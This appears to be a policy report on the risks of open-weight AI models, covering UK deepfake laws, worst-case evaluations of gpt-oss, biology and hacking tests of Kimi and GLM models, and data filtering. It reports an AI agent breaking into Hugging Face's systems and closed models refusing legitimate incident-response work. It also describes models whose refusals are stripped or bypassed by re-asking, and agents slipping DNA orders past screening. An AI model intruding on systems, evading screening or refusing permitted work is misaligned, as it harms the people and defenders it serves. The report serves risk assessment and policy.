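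The IWF wants a legal requirement that AI tools be safe by design. In a poll published with its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" systems are safe by design. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that any proposal would face the question "Will it make the British people safer?" A cost-benefit analysis would also include what people lose. Of the 15,349 variants that the Oxford researchers labelled, about 84% were neither deepfakes nor openly sexual, judging by their names and descriptions. A duty strict enough to make a general model hard to misuse would also affect the people who make and use those variants. Hawkins and colleagues thought that stronger filters and cleaner training data would have limited effect, because users can easily fine-tune a model at home.

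One UK measure removes a burden on developers. The law on possessing abuse imagery had prevented companies from checking whether their models would produce it. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, described a change that lets developers and other organisations run such tests. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot fix a fault in an open model afterwards.

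**Offences for purpose-built tools.** The UK has gone furthest here, with separate offences that took effect at different times. Since 6 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been a crime to use any tool to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool to be used for generating fake intimate images risks up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that they were doing this. Defendants are not liable if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

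The third offence covers tools for generating child abuse images. Under sections 72 to 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting, possessing or supplying one carries up to five years in prison. The government's factsheet on the Act describes the target as models "optimised" to create such material. Parliament has passed the offence, but in late August 2026 the official text still marked it as prospective, meaning that no start date had been set. Some press coverage treats it as already in force.

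The wording protects developers of general image models fairly well, since a model is not made or adapted for abuse just because somebody could misuse it. It is less clear what "all reasonable steps" in the section 99 offence means for someone who publishes weights and knows that users can strip out the filters. A cautious small developer might withhold a lawful model until a court has ruled. The offences also cover what UK nationals and organisations do abroad, but a foreigner who uploads a variant to a foreign site will be much harder to prosecute.

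The new Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including copies, within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). It also lets the government set up a list of known images so that platforms can block them immediately. In September Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images. In November it proposed tougher rules on child abuse imagery, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). These duties place almost no burden on lawful model users. They limit how far an image spreads, but they apply only after somebody has made it and don't cover images kept on a private computer.

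For sites that host models, the offences in the Act work as a takedown rule. A host commits no crime by storing a user's illegal generator if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A site like Hugging Face therefore does not have to inspect every upload, but a host that never checks its files is also safe from prosecution until somebody complains.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. A card company can act within days, even against a site based abroad, but the decision rests with its managers, who have little reason to distinguish illegal models from lawful adult ones. UK law also provides a slower route through the courts. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, and the court must find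 the order proportionate (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

### Evidence that any remedy worked

The best evidence comes from a host that enforced its own rule. Civitai bans photorealistic models of minors, and a study by Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site, though it found more than 34,000 variants depicting real people there. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery and was removing five to ten such models a month.

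The contrast is informative because the site, software and users were the same, and only the rule and its enforcement differed. Civitai's policy at the time prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, and uploaders exploited that gap. The result shows only that the ban kept such models off a public site, however. Offenders mostly trade in closed groups, and the IWF's counts kept rising.

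A comparison of the two hosts is weaker evidence. About 18% of the variants the researchers labelled on Civitai were deepfakes, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, whose policy forbids content published without the consent of the people it depicts. But the Civitai sample contained only lightweight fine-tunes, the kind deepfake makers prefer, so policy can't explain the whole gap. After Civitai's ban in 2025, journalists found copies of thousands of its models of real people on Hugging Face. Rules at one host move some of the supply to another unless the second host enforces its own rules.

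Uploads were concentrated enough to make this kind of enforcement practical. Only 2,804 accounts had posted the celebrity variants, and one account had posted 975 of them. Hosts could ban the busiest uploaders and require proof of consent for any model of a real person, with little burden on people who use the other variants. A ban on releasing general image models would burden those people far more and leave existing copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux in use. However, the jump after Flux suggests that such a ban might slow the growth of the harm.

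It is too early to judge the criminal offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the section 99 offence only on 15 October 2026. Researchers could repeat the Oxford count on several hosts, with data from before and after 29 June 2026, to see whether the supply of these tools fell or moved elsewhere.

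## OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss

Researchers can count sexual deepfakes after the fact, but a developer has to estimate the danger of an open model being used for engineered epidemics or large-scale hacking before any harm is done. OpenAI published such an estimate in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method.

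Until then, developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. That figure is of little use when users can remove the refusals. The OpenAI team therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested the results.

### The simulated attacker and the results

The team imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first made a version that refused almost no requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. Then they trained one version further in biology, with web access, and another in hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

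OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used its closed model o3 as a comparison. For the biology tests, it used a copy of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. For hacking, o3 was the only comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, helped run four more biology tests.

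| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Explaining failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web access |
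| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

Extra training in hacking achieved little. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed.

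OpenAI also had an absolute limit. Under its safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The company had judged o3 below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open models but did not significantly advance it, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

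### Whether the comparison justified the release

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, though gpt-oss would have looked safer beside ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product that OpenAI had treated as "High" in biology in July 2025. But the public could not use o3 without its refusals, and OpenAI could watch for misuse on its own servers. Someone with a retrained gpt-oss has roughly o3's knowledge of biology, with no refusals and nobody monitoring its use. The case that openness added little risk therefore depends on the comparison with other open models.

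That comparison was less thorough. The team did not retrain the rival models, so it underestimated the worst they could do and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. It tested no open rivals on hacking, and the argument there relies on gpt-oss's poor results.

Other developers have not supplied the missing figures. Paskov and colleagues found that few of them evaluate their open models properly. Current evaluation methods were designed mainly for closed models. To learn the worst that existing open models can do, a developer must usually retrain them itself, and few small firms or universities could afford a test on OpenAI's scale.

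Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

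The baseline for judging marginal risk has since changed considerably. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI published an open model called Beam and assessed its marginal risk against 12 other open models, including gpt-oss and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. All 13 models scored above 48%, and Beam came first with 61%, a point ahead of several others. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which it defines by comparison with similar open models.

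This is the "boiling frog" problem in practice. Wallace and colleagues had warned of it and asked developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a limit in 2025, but a rating that depends on comparable open models rises with them.

On the evidence of mid-2025, publishing gpt-oss was still a reasonable decision. The retrained model performed at or below the level of a closed model that OpenAI considered safe enough, and it added little to what people could already do with models they could download. Because the added risk was so small, the benefits did not have to be large to justify the release, though OpenAI did not estimate them. But every biology score came from questions on a screen, so this conclusion holds only if those scores reflect what a person could do with the model.

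### How far AI helps a novice

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half of the participants had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

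Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further on almost every intermediate step, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

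The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success nearly two-thirds of the time. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

A second experiment found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to answer questions on virology, laboratory planning and the design of genetic material. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did even better on their own.

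Both experiments used models from around mid-2025, so the type of task probably explains most of the difference. AI gave people answers, but many still could not do the work by hand. OpenAI's tests consisted of questions like those in the second experiment, so they probably overstated what a novice could achieve with gpt-oss in a laboratory. They may have missed more of the danger from people with some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers.

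Models have improved a good deal since then. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it outscored every human expert on the question-based tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many older biology tests no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real threats. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can also make a first attempt at using specialist biology software. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the best closed models on the market, although closed developers also hold back their strongest systems.

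Reflection ran a small trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but no group worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much either model helps beyond internet access alone. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Ten people are too few to show how often a novice would do that well, and rare successes matter most when the harm is an epidemic.

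### What openness adds to biological misuse

In mid-2025, openness probably accounted for little of this risk because closed models were poorly guarded. Almost 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from these models.

Closed developers have since strengthened their safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous request, while the best open model refused fewer than half. Beam refused about 65% when Reflection ran the test, but its users can train it to stop refusing. Refusal scores also don't measure how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Still, if closed safeguards keep improving, the marginal risk of an open model will rise even if the open model stays the same.

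Developers of closed models can also see misuse. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the company could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. The developer of an open model would probably never have learned of those users. Nobody can count similar misuse of open models, so officials can conclude very little from a lack of known cases.

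### Whether defence can keep up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that biology may favour attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. He said that tests should settle whether this worry is justified, and he opposed banning open models as a category.

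More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had argued in a letter that month that open models strengthen defence because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Some evidence from hacking supports this. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked the work. The companies' argument is much weaker for biology, because a government can't manufacture and distribute a vaccine in the few days a software company may need to fix a flaw and send the repair to its customers.

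A better reply is the NTIA's point that an attacker needs more than information. Hong and colleagues found that most novices failed in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided. Governments can also guard against the steps that lead to an outbreak. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which suppliers check whether a customer is requesting dangerous genetic material. This would cover attackers who use closed models, open models or none, without restricting people who use open models for other work.

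But screening has to improve along with the models. SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can get a DNA sequence past screening software, with scores from 0 to 100%. When Reflection ran the test, Kimi K3 averaged 46% and Beam 28%. Reflection ordered no DNA, and a supplier might well have caught any orders, but suppliers should expect customers to have this kind of help from AI agents.

If attackers do have the advantage in biology, that increases the harm in the net-benefit formula. It does not change the share of that harm due to openness, because someone who tricked a closed model would have the same advantage.

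### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

The filter worked in two stages. Software first compared every document with a list of suspicious terms and passed the over 90% that had fewer than two matches. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing used in training. At that ratio, the filter would add about $0.8 million to a $100 million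 training run.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder form of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the filtering still made the knowledge hard to restore. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

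This is far better than refusal training, but a determined attacker could go further. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that more steps would cost little. They think finding good data would be harder, since the collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and contains no truly hazardous material.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could read the material without the model. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this reply is too optimistic, because their internet-only group could also read whatever it found and still did about four times worse than the group with AI.

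Mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did as well in biology as the company's o4-mini, which had no such cut. Strict filtering, however, removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the filtered material. Their finding that filtering does almost no harm therefore does not cover the people it is most likely to affect.

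### Modules that a developer can delete

Researchers at the technology company AE Studio and at Anthropic have tried to spare those users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small blocks to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology block always learns from it, but the shared part learns from it only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the block. The developer can delete the block from the copy it publishes and keep the full version for approved users.

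The researchers compared this modular method with filtering by training an 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run did about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the computing power. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject, the blocks worked better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model performed as well as one 60% of the way through. This may be the more useful result, because real filters miss documents.

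Roland and colleagues also checked whether filtering still works as models grow, which the *Deep Ignorance* experiments had left open. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened, while performance on everything else held up. Beam, one of the largest open models, has 501 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

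The modular models also faced a much weaker attack, which used about half a million tokens of retraining text, compared with 300 million in the earlier study. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, they think separating them may be impossible.

Some developers already restrict biology models to approved users. OpenAI, for example, has given GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted partners, including some in biodefence. A rule that combined a stripped-down public version with vetted access to the full one would harm the innovation commons much less than a ban on open weights, because most people who build on open models have no use for advanced virology. It would do more harm to a small laboratory that cannot get approval, or to a hospital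 that must run the full model on its own machines.

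## Kimi K3 and the measured risk of hacking

Hacking is easier to test realistically than making a biological weapon because the whole attack takes place on computers. Testers can give a model real software or a copy of an office network and see how far it gets.

In July 2026 the UK and US governments tested the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its weights were public. The Beijing company Moonshot AI began offering K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US testing centre, published their results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only after people could download it, so the eleven days between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights were a useful chance to test earlier. The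 US government has nevertheless chosen to leave open models out of its risk review, a choice Tech Policy Press argued against.

### Browser flaws and a simulated company network

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw is worth 16 marks. The easiest marks are for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, harder ones are for reading and changing its memory, and the hardest are for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model's score is the share of all marks it earns.

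The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited up to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
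| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from a chart that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes. K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

K3 was therefore better at hacking than any earlier open model, which is the comparison the NTIA's third condition requires. Its eight-point lead on ExploitBench was probably real, since GLM-5.2's score on the same test moved by only about three points between evaluations. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published six days earlier.

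A model that succeeds only once in ten tries can still be dangerous because attempts are cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, an attacker who succeeded once in ten tries would pay about $460 per success.

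On a real network, the nine failed attempts might expose the attacker. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route through the network exists and gave the model initial access. Many companies still have small, weakly defended systems, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack such systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to do so.

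The tests have other weaknesses. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Scores can also be too high when a model remembers code from its training. The security company Irregular tested a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular reviewed the successful runs and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them. Closed models also use remembered code. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and a well-funded attacker would, so those models' scores may understate the risk.

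### Safeguards and the missing comparison

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a criminal purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without the criminal framing. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused now and then, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

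Users can also remove the refusals altogether. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the jargon for models modified this way.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the closed models in the table to measure the most each model could do. Ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. Estimating how much K3 added to what criminals could already do would require comparing it with the guarded versions, which the assessment does not do. A separate test by the non-profit SaferAI suggests that the difference would be large. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. So K3 could be far weaker than the best closed models and still be the most useful hacking model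 available to many criminals.

### How testers measure the lag

Both governments also estimate the capability lag between closed and open models. CAISI uses a statistical method designed for school exams, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Because each task has its own difficulty, CAISI can place models tested on different tasks on one scale.

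In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On the published scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so this gap multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI plots the scores of successive leading models from each country against their release dates. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

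The choice of tests greatly affects the results. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its announcement, V4 Pro appeared to match American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some with unpublished tasks, which developers can't easily train for. In its technical paper, DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted.

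Later estimates vary just as much. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI put it about four months behind. The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a hacking index from Epoch AI.

| Open model | Measured by | Abilities tested | Lag |
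|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five fields together | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Several fields together | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
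| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a hacking lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed, though Barry's figure would fit inside that older range. It is unclear whether open models lag more in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest they lag less, but Epoch AI once put the average lag in general ability at three months, about half its figure for hacking. A legislator would do better to plan for any lag between four and eight months than to pick one number.

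### How much time a rule could buy

If the United States forbade its developers to publish the weights of their strongest models, Chinese open models would still reach the same level after four to eight months. The ban could therefore delay the danger by no more than that.

A ban on a weaker model would delay attackers less. If somebody had stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, attackers would have waited about a month for a better model. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the same test on GLM-5.3, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. A restriction that developers in both the US and China obeyed could delay attackers longer.

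Delaying an open model reduces the damage from hacking only if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws. Otherwise the damage just comes later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new hacking ability does $100 million of damage a month once criminals have it, until defenders have fixed the flaws it exposes. Defenders need ten months from the day the first closed model has the ability, and safeguards keep criminals from using that model. If an open model catches up after four months, the damage lasts six months and costs $600 million. If it catches up after seven, the damage costs $300 million. A rule that delayed the open model by one month would prevent $100 million of damage, and the government would have to weigh that against a month of lost benefits.

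Anthropic tried to use such a wait. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later. Repairing flaws and getting everyone to install the repairs takes much longer than finding them. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

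Z.ai imposed a shorter delay itself, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough time to find out what a model can do, but too short to protect the world's software against it.

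### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week before the K3 assessment came out, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run its code. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

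Hugging Face's own AI monitoring had detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the staff sent the attack logs to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

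By the NTIA's test, this is a marginal benefit of open models, since the closed ones refused to do the job. The benefit is limited, because the staff already knew about the intrusion and still had to close the holes, rebuild machines and replace credentials themselves. Closed providers could also register emergency responders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for organisations that want their strongest hacking tools. That would keep the responders' requests from being blocked, but a company would still have to send its attack data to an outsider. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

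The intrusion came from closed models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model, with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. A ban on open weights would not have affected the attacker, but it would have taken away the tool that the defenders used.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

When Kapoor and colleagues rated this risk as low in 2024, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to good tools and that better models would not favour attackers. Both assumptions now look weaker. Defenders in a programme like Anthropic's get a head start of some months, but Hugging Face's staff had worse access than their attacker.

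The balance is worst just after a software maker publishes a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report on GLM-5.3's ability to exploit published fixes. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of the model to combine two known flaws into an exploit for Chrome. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which also helps against attackers who use closed models.

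Large companies that install updates within days may be better off overall, since they can use the same models to check their own code. A small firm with old software and nobody in charge of security is probably worse off. Moonshot has argued that open models help most with neglected older systems because more people can afford to inspect them, but this benefit depends on someone doing the inspection.

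There is little evidence of real attacks with Kimi or GLM models. In June 2026 a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its safeguards, which shows interest but not a break-in. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the model would have performed poorly on longer attacks. GLM-5.2 completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios, whereas GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13.

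The lack of confirmed cases proves little here, as in biology. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it could not tell whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model. The answer came out because OpenAI could examine its own systems.

### Taking the hacking material out of K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about hacking from the text and practice tasks it used in the later stages of training, but kept the general programming material.

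Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On its internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the published one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Removing the material more than halved the model's odds of solving a task, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

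This fits the earlier evidence from biology, where mild filtering had little effect. Hacking is probably harder to filter than virology, because much of it is ordinary programming used for harm, and a model that can find and fix faults in code already has many of the skills needed to exploit them. Fine-tuning on hacking exercises might also restore some of what Moonshot removed, although an attacker has little reason to fine-tune a model that already scores 81%.

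Moonshot said its aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release weights with greater cyber capability every time a closed model improves, which is the "boiling frog" problem again. Outsiders can at least check whether a model meets this aim, and the K3 assessment shows that government testers can do so before the weights are public.

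The precaution affected most users very little, since K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability. Security teams lose more, because they often exploit a flaw themselves to prove that it is real. A rule that required every developer to take the same precaution would burden the innovation commons much less than a ban on open weights would. But it would prevent little harm for now, because people who want a hacking model can already download GLM-5.3.

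## What American firms gain from Chinese open models

American companies use some of the Chinese models that worry security officials to answer customer messages and write code. Officials can estimate part of what a rule removing these models would cost the companies. Much of the recent evidence comes from lawmakers who wanted to warn against the models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies adopt open models from China. The committees received documents and briefings from three companies, as well as classified briefings, and drew on work by government agencies and outside researchers.

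### How much American companies use them

The committees took their best-known figure from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests on to models from many developers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. A month earlier, OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* put the share of Chinese models alone at nearly 60% among US companies, so the two counts probably cover different customers or models.

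The share of open models has grown quickly by either measure. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens across customers in all countries between May and September 2025.

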